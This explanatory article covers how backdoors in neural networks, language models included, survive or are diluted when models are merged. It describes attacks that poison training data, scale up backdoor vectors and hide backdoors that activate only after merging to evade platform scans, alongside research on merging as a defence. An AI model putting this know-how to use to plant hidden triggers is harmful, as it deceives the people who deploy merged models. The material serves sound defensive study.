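# Model merging and backdoors: when combining models removes hidden behaviour and when it passes it on

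## What is model merging, and how does a backdoor enter a merge?

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks of the same architecture into one network, without further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts and that determine the network's output. Merging takes little computation, so anyone can download a few models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and combine them on a home computer without seeing the data that other people used to train them.

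One of the downloaded models may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word or a small patch in the corner of an image. Merging sometimes weakens the backdoor until it no longer works, and sometimes passes it on to the new model at nearly full strength.

### From a base model to a merged one

The models in a merge usually descend from one base model, a large network that a company or laboratory has pre-trained on general data. Other people then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset, such as mathematics problems or conversations in Japanese. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that individual weights in ordinary fine-tuned language models usually changed by no more than 0.002. They could also discard 90% of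 the changes at random, and in some models 99%, with hardly any loss of ability, provided they scaled up the remaining changes.

A fine-tuned model is its base model plus a small correction to the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named this correction the task vector. It equals the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, parameter by parameter. Delta is the more general term for the difference between any two models' weights.

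Arithmetic on these vectors makes sense because the models share a common ancestor. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn nearly the same function and still have very different weights, because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. Averaging networks that started from different random weights therefore blends unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) attributes that partly to pre-training, which fixes the arrangement of the units before fine-tuning begins.

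The models whose weights go into a merge are its parent models. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the base weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights of parent $i$, the standard formula for a merge of $N$ parents is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the task vector of parent $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its merging coefficient, the number that multiplies that vector in the sum. Merging methods differ in how they choose the coefficients and in what they do to the task vectors before adding them.

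Simple averaging sets every coefficient to $1/N$. The coefficients then add up to one, so the base weights cancel out and the result is the mean of the parents. In task arithmetic, Ilharco and colleagues multiply all the task vectors by one coefficient, which they chose by testing on held-out data.

The other two common methods alter the task vectors before adding them. TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), first resets the smaller changes in each task vector to zero, keeping the largest 20% in the default recipe. For each weight, it then checks whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total in magnitude, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE, from Yu and colleagues, sets a random share $p$ of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, so that the expected total change stays the same. One of the other methods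 then combines the resulting vectors.

Merging methods can give very different values for the same weight. Suppose a weight is 0.5000 in the base model, 0.5020 in one parent and 0.4990 in another, so the task vectors hold +0.0020 and −0.0010 at that position. Simple averaging gives 0.5005, and task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 gives 0.5003. If both changes survive trimming and the final scaling is 1, TIES keeps the positive change and drops the negative one, so the merged weight is 0.5020, as in the first parent. DARE at $p = 0.9$ sets the +0.0020 to zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise scales it up to +0.0200. A backdoor is also a set of weight changes, so the choice of method affects how much of it ends up in the merged model.

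People merge models either to do one task better or to combine different skills. In same-task merging, the parents are fine-tuned for the same task with different settings or different portions of the data. In *Model soups* (2022), averaging such models often produced a better model than the usual practice of keeping only the best one. In multi-task merging, the parents have different skills. For example, merging a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese might produce a model that can handle programming requests in Japanese. Crisostomi reports that industry mostly uses same-task merging, whereas the open-source community prefers multi-task merging, often of models whose training data is not public.

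Multi-task merging normally lowers accuracy somewhat. When Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of two image-classification tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists. The best merge of all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%. Yadav and colleagues measured a much wider gap on a small vision model. The specialists averaged 90.5% accuracy, while merging them by simple averaging gave 65.8% and a TIES merge gave 72.4%. This loss matters when judging whether a backdoor has survived.

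### What a backdoor is, and how to measure one

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small pattern pasted at a fixed position that makes the model classify any traffic sign as a stop sign. In a language model, it might be a keyword in the prompt that makes the model give a harmful reply it would otherwise refuse to give.

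The classic way to implant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some ordinary training examples, replaces their correct answers with the desired wrong one, and mixes them with clean examples. Standard fine-tuning then rewards correct answers on the clean examples and the attacker's answer on the poisoned ones. The two sets rarely conflict, so the model learns both behaviours. An attacker who controls the training procedure can instead build the backdoor into the training objective, by adding a weighted backdoor loss on triggered data to the ordinary loss on clean data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a few poisoned examples were enough to make a safety-trained language model produce harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared.

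The same fine-tuning run produces both the useful skill and the backdoor, so the task vector $\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$ contains both. The merging formula multiplies this whole vector by its coefficient and adds it to the base model, which is how a backdoor enters a merge.

Researchers use two numbers to describe the result. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which an attacker wants to keep high to avoid suspicion. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A backdoored model that hasn't been merged often has an ASR close to 100%.

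An ASR above zero does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor, because a clean model also misclassifies some triggered inputs, and some of those errors match the attacker's target. Suppose a clean model sorts reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, and an attacker wants triggered negative reviews to be labelled positive. If the model's errors fall equally on both classes, it already labels 10% of negative reviews positive, so its ASR is 10% without any attack. With ten classes, the same accuracy and evenly spread errors give an ASR of a little over 1%. That rises to about 10% if the tester forgets to exclude inputs that truly belong to the target class, because the model correctly assigns most of them to that class.

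Two other effects can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even without a backdoor. First, a trigger patch may cause errors by covering part of the picture, and an attacker can tune its pattern to exploit a weakness already in the base model. Second, merging can add errors. In the small vision model of Yadav and colleagues, simple averaging left about a third of the answers wrong, and any of those answers could be the target class. An ASR of 12% in a backdoored merge is therefore hard to interpret without the ASR of a clean merge made in the same way, which might be 10% or 1%.

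*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which attacks merges of language models, does not subtract this floor. It reports the raw success rate on the grounds that the base model and the clean merged models strongly resist its attacks. That seems reasonable when the attacker wants a strange fixed reply that no clean model would produce by accident. It seems less reasonable for classification with few classes, or for jailbreaks, where a clean model may already comply with some harmful requests.

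### What the attacker controls

Most research assumes a single dishonest contributor, who fine-tunes the base model for some task, implants a backdoor and shares the model. The other models in the merge are clean. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. The attacker may upload a model with excellent scores to a public site, where somebody picks it up for a merge. Or several companies may agree to pool models that each has trained on private data, and one of them contributes a backdoored model.

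The attacker has complete control over that one model, including its training data and procedure, but only until it is published. In both *BadMerging* and *RogueMerge*, the attacker does not know which other models will go into the merge, which method the victim will use or what coefficients the victim will pick. Not knowing the coefficients is a serious handicap. Zhang and colleagues used 0.3 for task arithmetic in *BadMerging*, Yadav and colleagues give 0.4 as the recommended value, and a simple average of ten parents multiplies each task vector by only 0.1. The attacker can count only on the base model, because the parents have to share it.

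A backdoor can target the attacker's own task or a different one. *BadMerging* calls the first kind an on-task attack. For example, the attacker contributes a model for recognising everyday objects and wants the merged model to mislabel those same objects. In an off-task attack, the same contribution makes the merged model misread traffic signs, even though its ability to read them came from another parent. The attacker may not even know that the merge will include a traffic-sign model.

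The published model also has to perform well, or nobody will choose it. For example, Ilharco and colleagues, who had no attacker in mind, searched Hugging Face for models that could improve four text classifiers. They found 427 compatible models, tried adding each one's task vector, and kept whichever did best on held-out data, which raised average performance from 78.1 to 78.6. This kind of selection tests only for ordinary usefulness, which a careful attacker preserves.

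Chen and colleagues add a third party to the set-up, a platform that scans uploaded models for backdoors before releasing them. Their attacker publishes a model that behaves safely even when the trigger is present, and the backdoor works only after someone merges the model. An earlier attack of this kind required the attacker to control every model in the merge, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic.

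### How common merging is

Merging spread quickly once there was simple software for it. The company Arcee released an open-source library called MergeKit, and *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) reported that it had already helped people merge thousands of models. For example, mergekit-community's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Coder Merge Tool use*, released on Hugging Face, averages two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a general assistant and a programming specialist, with a weight of 0.5 each. The recipe is a few lines long and names the two parents but no base model, since simple averaging does not need one. Anyone who later wants to inspect the weight changes therefore has no obvious reference point.

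The best count of merges comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of all models on Hugging Face up to 3 February 2026 and found 14,455 merged models among the 685,139 whose ancestry they could trace, or about 2%. The count could be too low because it relies on the parentage that uploaders declare, so it misses unlabelled merges. It could also be too high because it seems to cover more than the combining of weights within one architecture. Their example of a merge is a vision-language model from Nvidia, which joins an image encoder to a Qwen language model.

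The share of merges appears to be much higher among models that people enter into competitions. Crisostomi puts it at roughly 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open language models, but gives no source for the figure. People merge popular base models many times. Chen and colleagues counted over 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two parents in the MergeKit example.

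These figures don't measure how often a merge includes a model from an untrustworthy stranger. Wei and colleagues found that most models on Hugging Face have few or no descendants, while a small minority account for a disproportionate share of later work. An attacker's model will probably go unused if it stays obscure, but if it becomes a popular choice for merging, it could end up in dozens of merges with no further effort from the attacker.

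Merging can remove a backdoor, because combining the backdoored model with clean ones shrinks the attacker's changes to a fraction of their original size. It can also spread the backdoor from one contributor's upload into models whose users have never heard of that contributor.

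## Why would averaging weaken a backdoor?

Averaging gives each parent model only a share of the merged weights. If every parent has learned the same task, their shares add up and the merged model keeps the skill. A backdoor that only one parent contains gets only that parent's share, and if the share is small enough, the trigger no longer changes the merged model's answer. Researchers call this effect dilution.

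### The backdoor as a vector

Take $n$ parent models fine-tuned from the same base for the same task, one of which has a backdoor. To keep things simple, suppose at first that the clean parents all have exactly the same task vector $\tau$. The backdoored parent then has the weights $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + b$, where $b$ stands for the extra changes that produce the backdoor. The simple average is

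$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{(\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + b) + (n-1)(\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau)}{n} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + \frac{b}{n}.$$

All $n$ parents supply $\tau$, so the average keeps it whole. Only one parent supplies $b$, so the average keeps one $n$th of it.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) named $b$ the backdoor vector and defined it as the weights of the backdoored fine-tuned model minus the weights of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The base weights cancel, so computing $b$ requires only the two fine-tuned models.

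Real training runs do not produce identical task vectors. Pawlak and colleagues compared task vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposed. Models fine-tuned for the same image-classification task scored between 0.54 and 0.56. Their task vectors share a large common part, which averaging preserves, while the changes particular to each model partly cancel. If ten task vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.55 with one another, their average is still about 77% as long as any one of them, whereas the backdoor vector shrinks to 10% of its length. Because training runs vary, the backdoor vector will usually contain some ordinary differences between two runs as well as the backdoor.

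Pawlak and colleagues added growing multiples of $b$ to a clean image classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A multiple of 0 gives the clean model and a multiple of 1 gives the backdoored one. As the multiple grew, accuracy on ordinary images stayed about level, while the attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply. By the formula above, an average of $n$ same-task models sits near the multiple $1/n$ on this curve. For ten models that is 0.1, and when Pawlak and colleagues merged one ordinary backdoored model with nine clean ones, the ASR was close to zero.

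The derivation also assumes that a model's weight changes split into a task part and a backdoor part. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP models in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They fine-tuned a backdoored model on 2,000 triggered images and used the resulting change in weights as an estimate of the backdoor's direction. The rest of the model's task vector served as the clean part. They then tested for weight disentanglement, which means that a model with both parts treats clean images like a model with only the clean part, and triggered images like a model with only the backdoor part. The predictions agreed well over a wide range of coefficients. Subtracting the estimated direction removed nearly all of the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by about 4%.

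A backdoor is spread through the model about as widely as a normal skill, not confined to a few tampered weights. Pawlak and colleagues scored how concentrated each vector was, from 0 for changes spread evenly over all the weights to 1 for a change in a single weight. Ordinary task vectors and backdoor vectors both scored about 0.33.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. On a typical image, the correct label leads the attacker's label by 2 points. At full strength, the trigger adds 6 points to the attacker's label. If the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion to the backdoor vector, the attacker's label leads the correct label by $6/n - 2$ points in an average of $n$ models.

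| Models averaged | Points added by the trigger | Lead of the correct label | Net score for the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Backdoor fires |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Backdoor fires |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tie |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Backdoor fails |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 | Backdoor fails |

The average of four models still contains the backdoor, but at a quarter of its original strength, which is too little to change the answer. Clean images are unaffected at every stage because the 6 points appear only with the trigger. This is consistent with the flat accuracy that Pawlak and colleagues measured.

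Real images differ in how far the correct label leads. The trigger would still change the prediction for an image with a lead of 0.5 in an average of ten models, but not for one with a lead of 4 in an average of two. The ASR is the share of triggered images whose lead is smaller than $6/n$. If most leads are similar, the ASR drops sharply over a small range of $n$, even though the backdoor vector shrinks smoothly.

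The example also depends on having only one attacker. Two contributors who implanted the same backdoor would together add 12 points, and the backdoor would fire in averages of up to five models instead of two.

### When the other parents have different skills

In multi-task merging, the clean parents have learned different tasks from the backdoored parent, and their task vectors point in other directions. *BadMerging* reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between the task vectors of different image-classification tasks. In language models, *RogueMerge* reports an average similarity of about −0.01 between backdoor attack vectors and benign task vectors, and 0.006 for attack vectors that make a model easier to jailbreak.

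Cosine similarities near zero are expected for unrelated changes to a very large model. Two random directions in a space with 100 million dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of around 0.0001. Fine-tuning is not random, but training on car models and training on traffic signs correct different mistakes, so there is little reason to expect the two runs to change the same weights in the same way. The similarity of 0.042 is well above chance, which suggests that image tasks have something in common, but it is far below the roughly 0.55 for two models with the same task.

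Averaging weakens a backdoor almost entirely by scaling it down, because task vectors from clean models for other tasks are nearly orthogonal to the backdoor vector and do little to cancel it. Suppose nine clean task vectors, each as long as the backdoor vector, have a cosine similarity of −0.01 with it. When all ten are averaged, dividing by ten cuts the backdoor to 0.100 of its strength, and the nine clean vectors lower that only to 0.091.

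In a multi-task merge, the coefficient shrinks the backdoored model's useful skill along with the backdoor, because no other parent supplies that skill. The merge therefore protects less than the same-task formula suggests. In the invented example, suppose the base model and fine-tuning each contribute 1 point of the correct label's 2-point lead. If the backdoored model is merged with clean models for unrelated tasks at a coefficient of 0.3, the lead falls to 1.3 and the trigger adds 1.8, so the backdoor fires. If it is instead averaged with same-task models at a weight of 0.3, the trigger still adds 1.8 but the lead stays at 2, so the backdoor narrowly fails.

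Vectors with a small cosine similarity can still interfere with one another. When Ilharco and colleagues merged models for eight image tasks, the merged model lost nearly 9% of the specialists' accuracy, even though the vectors were almost orthogonal overall. This interference may also damage a backdoor, but the formula does not predict how much.

### Where the simple division breaks down

Averaging divides $b$ by exactly $n$ in the weights, but inferring that the backdoor's effect also falls to one $n$th assumes that the network responds roughly linearly to small weight changes. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and attribute such a response to large models with extensive pre-training, but they tested it only on CLIP-like image models.

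Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derived a limit on the error. They compare the features of a merged model, meaning the internal numbers it computes for an input, with the same mixture of the two parents' features. If the merge gives one parent a share $\alpha$ and the other $1-\alpha$, the difference between the two is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\, H\, \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

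Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the distance between the parents' weights, and $H$ is a cap on the curvature, or how sharply the features bend as the weights move from one parent to the other. Doubling the distance quadruples the limit on the error. The limit is highest for an equal mixture, and for a mixture of one tenth to nine tenths it is 36% as high. Fine-tuning from a common base keeps the parents close together, so the linear approximation is usually reasonable. Long or aggressive fine-tuning moves them apart and raises the limit. The formula gives a worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller.

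Even if a model's features changed linearly with the merging coefficient, its final decision would not. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of triggered images while varying the backdoored model's coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, the features formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell, they drifted apart, and near 0 they were spread out according to what the images actually showed. The features moved steadily, but the boundary of the attacker's class is curved, so one triggered image fell inside that class at coefficients of both 0 and 1 but outside it at 0.3. It was inside at 0 because its trigger already fooled the base model. A backdoor that works at two coefficients may therefore fail at one between them, a problem that later attacks tried to solve.

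The length of the attacker's vector matters as much as its share of the average. The formula divides $b$ by $n$ however long $b$ is, so a backdoor vector five times as long needs five times as many parents to be diluted to the same final strength. Simple averaging does not limit the length of the vector a contributor submits.

The coefficients also need not depend on the number of parents. The 0.3 that the *BadMerging* experiments used for task arithmetic stays the same however many models are merged, whereas a simple average gives each parent less weight as the number grows. In the invented example, if the correct label's lead stays at 2, the attacker is 0.2 points behind with a coefficient of 0.3 and 0.4 points ahead with a coefficient of 0.4, regardless of how many clean models are added.

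TIES departs further from the formula because it averages only the changes that survive its trimming and sign check. Where only the attacker's change survives, it enters the merge at full size before the final scaling. Other methods choose separate coefficients for each layer, so they may dilute a backdoor more in some layers than in others.

### Federated learning and the attacker's reply

Dilution was a known obstacle for attackers in federated learning before merging became popular. In federated learning, many participants, such as phone users, train copies of a shared model on their own data. A server then combines their weight changes into a new shared model and repeats the process for many rounds.

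Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, first tried training one participant's copy of the model on poisoned data. Combining the participants' updates cancelled most of the backdoor, and the shared model quickly lost the rest. In one test, a pixel pattern was supposed to make an image classifier label images as birds. Poisoning alone left the pattern's success rate at 10%, the share of birds in the dataset.

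They solved this by enlarging the update before submitting it. In both of their experiments, one with images and one with next-word prediction, the server multiplied each participant's change by 1/100. The attacker therefore multiplied the malicious change by 100, which restored it to full strength in the combined model. As long as the honest participants' changes roughly cancel, the attacker's model replaces the shared one. A single malicious update in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without hurting the main task. The rate then declined as honest participants continued training.

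Later work found this method less dependable. Experiments in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) showed that honest changes do not fully cancel during training, so the scaling factor had to be tuned between 1 and the number of participants. The factor had to be higher when participants' data were more similar. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling the malicious weights by 5 and by 10 raised the ASR only slightly and reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates the replacement attack as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. It also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over successive rounds. This fading comes from further training, which a merge does not include.

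Scaling up is harder to hide in model merging than in federated learning. Federated systems often use cryptography that prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, so nobody sees when one is 100 times too large. A contributor to a merge publishes a complete model that other people can test, and multiplying its entire task vector by ten would probably ruin it. The attacker can instead enlarge only the backdoor vector, as *Merge Hijacking* (2025) does for language models. A larger factor raised the ASR after merging but lowered performance on the merged tasks. The flat accuracy that Pawlak and colleagues measured therefore probably doesn't hold for arbitrarily long backdoor vectors.

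### Repairing a model by moving its weights

Defenders have also looked for nearby weights that keep a model's skill but remove its backdoor. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used mode connectivity, the finding that a curved path of equally good models often links two separately trained networks. The straight line between the networks may pass through poor models, so defenders have to find the curve by training.

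They started with two image classifiers trained on the same poisoned data, both with an ASR close to 100%. They described the path by the formula

$$(1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two models' weights, $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ is a third set of weights that bends the path. They trained $\theta$ on a small amount of clean data so that models along the whole path would be accurate. A tenth of the way along, the ASR had dropped to nearly zero with little loss of clean accuracy.

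At $t = 0.1$, the model is 81% $w_1$, 18% $\theta$ and 1% $w_2$. Both $w_1$ and $w_2$ contain the backdoor, so most of this result must come from the clean training of $\theta$ rather than from dilution. Adding random noise to the weights of one of the two CIFAR-10 models did not remove the backdoor. It cut the model's clean accuracy to 21% and left the ASR at 97%.

In some tests, the path model also weakened the backdoor more than ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did. With 250 clean images of house numbers, both methods gave 89% clean accuracy, but the ASR was 4.3% for the path model and 63% after fine-tuning. With only 50 clean images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the path model's clean accuracy fell to 63%, although its ASR was only 2.5%.

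Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, moved a backdoored version of the language model BERT back towards its base, whose clean pre-trained weights anyone can download from a trusted source. They reset a random portion of the backdoored weights to their pre-trained values, then fine-tuned the mixed model on a small clean dataset. They also reset the internal representations of the 200 words whose weights had changed most suspiciously, since some attacks hide the backdoor there.

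On three sentiment-classification datasets, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to between 12% and 18%, while accuracy dropped by about 2 points. Fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 100%. Part of the remaining ASR is ordinary error. On the dataset with the lowest accuracy, the repaired models were right 89.5% of the time, so a clean model with the same accuracy would have an ASR of about 10%. The measured ASR was 16.6%. The method failed in some cases, including one word-triggered backdoor on film reviews that kept an ASR of 66%.

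Mixing a backdoored model with its base model weakens both its task performance and the backdoor, so the mixture needs further training. Averaging with clean models trained on the same task avoids the loss of performance, because those models can also do the task. In the experiments, keeping the weights that had changed most gave a higher average attack success rate than keeping a random selection. This held on all three datasets, with 23.4% instead of 12.0% on Amazon reviews, for example. The backdoor seems to lie disproportionately in the larger changes, so merging methods that discard small changes, such as TIES, might preserve more of it than random deletion does.

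More recent defences for language models use a merge directly. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' answers, describes merging two poisoned graders in equal parts. If their triggers differ, each model lacks the other's backdoor and can dilute it. Halving would not have been enough in the invented example, so the approach depends on how strong the backdoor is before merging. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with a clean model that the defender trains for the purpose, using little compute because only a small set of added weights is adjusted. In its experiments, this clean model worked about as well as a fully fine-tuned one, since it had to neutralise the backdoor but did not have to excel at the task.

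## How much do ordinary backdoors lose in a merge?

Most backdoor attacks target a single model that somebody downloads and runs unchanged. An ordinary backdoor of this kind usually loses most of its strength in a merge, and in some experiments it stopped working. In other experiments, ordinary backdoors kept nearly all their strength after merging, or triggers worked better on tasks whose own models were clean.

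### Cleaning text classifiers by averaging

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, first proposed merging to clean a backdoored model. They worked mainly with BERT and four datasets: SST-2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative), OLID (spotting offensive tweets), AG News (sorting news into four topics) and QNLI (deciding whether a passage answers a question).

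Each dataset had five backdoored models, each made with a different attack that altered 20% of the training examples. BadNet inserts rare strings of letters such as "tq", and InsertSent inserts a sentence. Syntactic rewrites the input with an unusual sentence structure. LWS replaces words with synonyms, and BITE introduces several words that the poisoned training data links to the attacker's label.

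Arora and colleagues then averaged the five backdoored models with one clean model, each weighted one sixth, and tested the merged model with all five kinds of trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over the five attacks.

| Dataset | Backdoored models | Merge of six | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
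| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

Merging removed 99% of the backdoors' effect on AG News, 94% on SST-2, 87% on QNLI and 85% on OLID. These figures count only the attack success rate above the clean model's. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by at most one point.

The floor on OLID is high partly because some triggers change what a tweet means. In one published sample, LWS replaces words with synonyms, and a tweet that calls somebody a clown ends up calling them a "performer". A clean model that gives this tweet the attacker's target label, "not offensive", is arguably right. An ASR of 50.5% on OLID is therefore much less serious than it looks.

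On every dataset, merging had a lower average ASR than three of the four existing defences tested. The fourth, DAN, uses the model's internal representations to detect poisoned inputs. It had a lower ASR than merging on OLID (27.2% against 50.5%) and QNLI (3.2% against 26.5%). Averaged over the four datasets, DAN's ASR was 19.8% and merging's was 25.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that merging consistently outperforms the other defences.

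DAN has one advantage in this comparison because it filters out suspicious inputs instead of labelling them, so it can score below the floor. Arora and colleagues also object that DAN has to know in advance exactly how many inputs are poisoned. Merging requires only other models for the same task, without clean data or a count of the poisoned inputs.

### What the cleaning depends on

The number of models merged mattered a lot. On SST-2, averaging a backdoored model with one clean model left an attack success rate (ASR) of 34.7% for InsertSent, 38.5% for Syntactic, 58.0% for BITE, 59.3% for BadNet and 66.1% for LWS. Averaging two models halves the backdoor vector, but half was still enough to change many answers, as in the invented example.

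Averaging the five backdoored models without a clean one worked better than merging one backdoored model with one clean model. It left 17.3% for BadNet and 4.0% for InsertSent, and adding a clean model as a sixth parent lowered these only to 12.7% and 3.9%. The five models had different triggers, so they diluted one another's backdoors, like the two poisoned graders in *BadJudge*. People who merge models may therefore get much of the benefit without finding a model they can trust, provided that the contributors did not implant the same backdoor.

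Arora and colleagues also merged the same backdoored SST-2 model with clean sentiment models trained on longer reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. The table gives the ASR in per cent for three of the attacks.

| Clean partners | BadNet | InsertSent | LWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 68.8 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 62.0 |
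| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 49.0 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 44.7 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 36.9 |

Merging with a single model trained on another dataset did little against BadNet, but merging with three such models worked about as well as the merge of six SST-2 models. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed between roughly 91% and 92% throughout.

In each of the first three rows, the backdoor vector shrinks to exactly half, as it does with a clean SST-2 partner. Yet BadNet's ASR ranges from 59.3% with that partner to 99.5% with the IMDB model, so dilution alone doesn't explain the results. The partner also has to push the answer towards the correct label to counter the trigger. A model trained on long IMDB reviews may do this less strongly on SST-2's short sentences, which would leave the trigger a smaller margin to overcome.

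Training time had a similar effect. When Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model trained for nine epochs (passes through the data) with a clean model trained for three, the ASR stayed at 67.3%, well above that of the other combinations of three, six and nine epochs. This is probably because the nine-epoch model contributed the longer vector. They then built 200 merges of all six models with randomly chosen training times, and the ASR was again close to that of a clean model.

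The amount of poisoned data hardly mattered. With LWS on SST-2, merging cut the ASR from 81.2% to 26.8% when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, and from 97.9% to 32.0% when 20% were. The merging method also made little difference among models for the same dataset. The average ASR on SST-2 was 23.1% with simple averaging, 22.8% with TIES and 23.5% with Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by an estimate of its importance to each parent. TIES preserved more of the backdoor than simple averaging only when the partner models came from other datasets, although the *Fine-mixing* experiments had given some reason to expect it to do so more generally.

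In the most realistic test, Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face without knowing how they had been trained. Judging by their names, several had been trained on tweets and one on poems. The researchers merged the backdoored SST-2 model with each of the 28 possible pairs of these classifiers, and the ASR fell far below that of the unmerged model. The merged models came closest to a clean model on BITE, but BITE also had the smallest difference to begin with, with an ASR of 81.5% before merging and 41.4% on a clean model.

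### Larger language models

The same six-model merge also worked on language models with seven billion parameters. Arora and colleagues trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. After merging, the five attacks had an average success rate of 17.0% on SST-2 for both Llama 2 and Mistral. On QNLI, the average was 19.0% for Llama 2 and 13.4% for Mistral, compared with 26.5% for BERT.

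For models that follow instructions and write free text, merging with one clean model was enough to remove most of the backdoor's effect. Arora and colleagues downloaded backdoored models from a backdoor-detection competition, without knowing how the organisers had built them. The trigger made these models write a fixed harmful string 98.5% of the time before merging and 2.0% after merging with one clean model. In another test, a trigger phrase that biased a model towards positive judgements worked 92% of the time before merging and 18% after, while a clean model gave the same answers 15% of the time.

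The cleaned model produced by the merge did worse than the clean model on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The clean model scored 61.8, the merged model 55.5 and the backdoored model 50.0. Someone who already has a good clean model gains nothing on this measure by merging it with a backdoored one.

Arora and colleagues list several limits of their work. All the models must share an architecture and produce the same kind of output, so a sentiment classifier can be merged only with other sentiment classifiers. Almost all the backdoors they tested came from poisoned data. They ran one test on RIPPLEs, an attack that tampers with pre-trained weights so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning, and merging neutralised it. They also have no theory to predict how many models must be merged to remove a given backdoor.

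Another limit of the experiments is that none of the attackers expected a merge. They trained each backdoor to work in its own model, with no reward for working at a sixth of its strength. The results therefore show how merging affects backdoors from careless or unlucky contributors, and are much weaker evidence about contributors who plan for a merge.

### Merges of models with different skills

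Plain backdoors often failed in multi-task merges too, although dilution should protect less there because the attacker's useful skill shrinks along with the backdoor. In the *BadMerging* experiments on CLIP image models, merging cut the attack success rate of BadNets, the image version of the BadNet attack, from 100% to 5% or less. According to Abdelraheem and colleagues, such failures led the BadMerging team to design an attack specifically for merging.

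An ordinary backdoor in a large language model stopped working completely after a merge. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to follow instructions and, in the same run, to answer with a fixed web address whenever the prompt contained the word "GoodMagic". Before merging, this worked on every triggered prompt. They then merged the model with three others, trained for mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. The backdoor's success rate fell to 0% with each of the four merging methods in their main comparison, whether or not the prompts resembled those used to train the backdoor.

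Their explanation is that a language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, so the effects of small shifts in the weights add up over the length of the answer. For example, if a merge lowers the chance of the right token to 80% at each step, a ten-token answer comes out intact only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). An image classifier chooses just one label from a fixed set, so the effects don't accumulate in this way.

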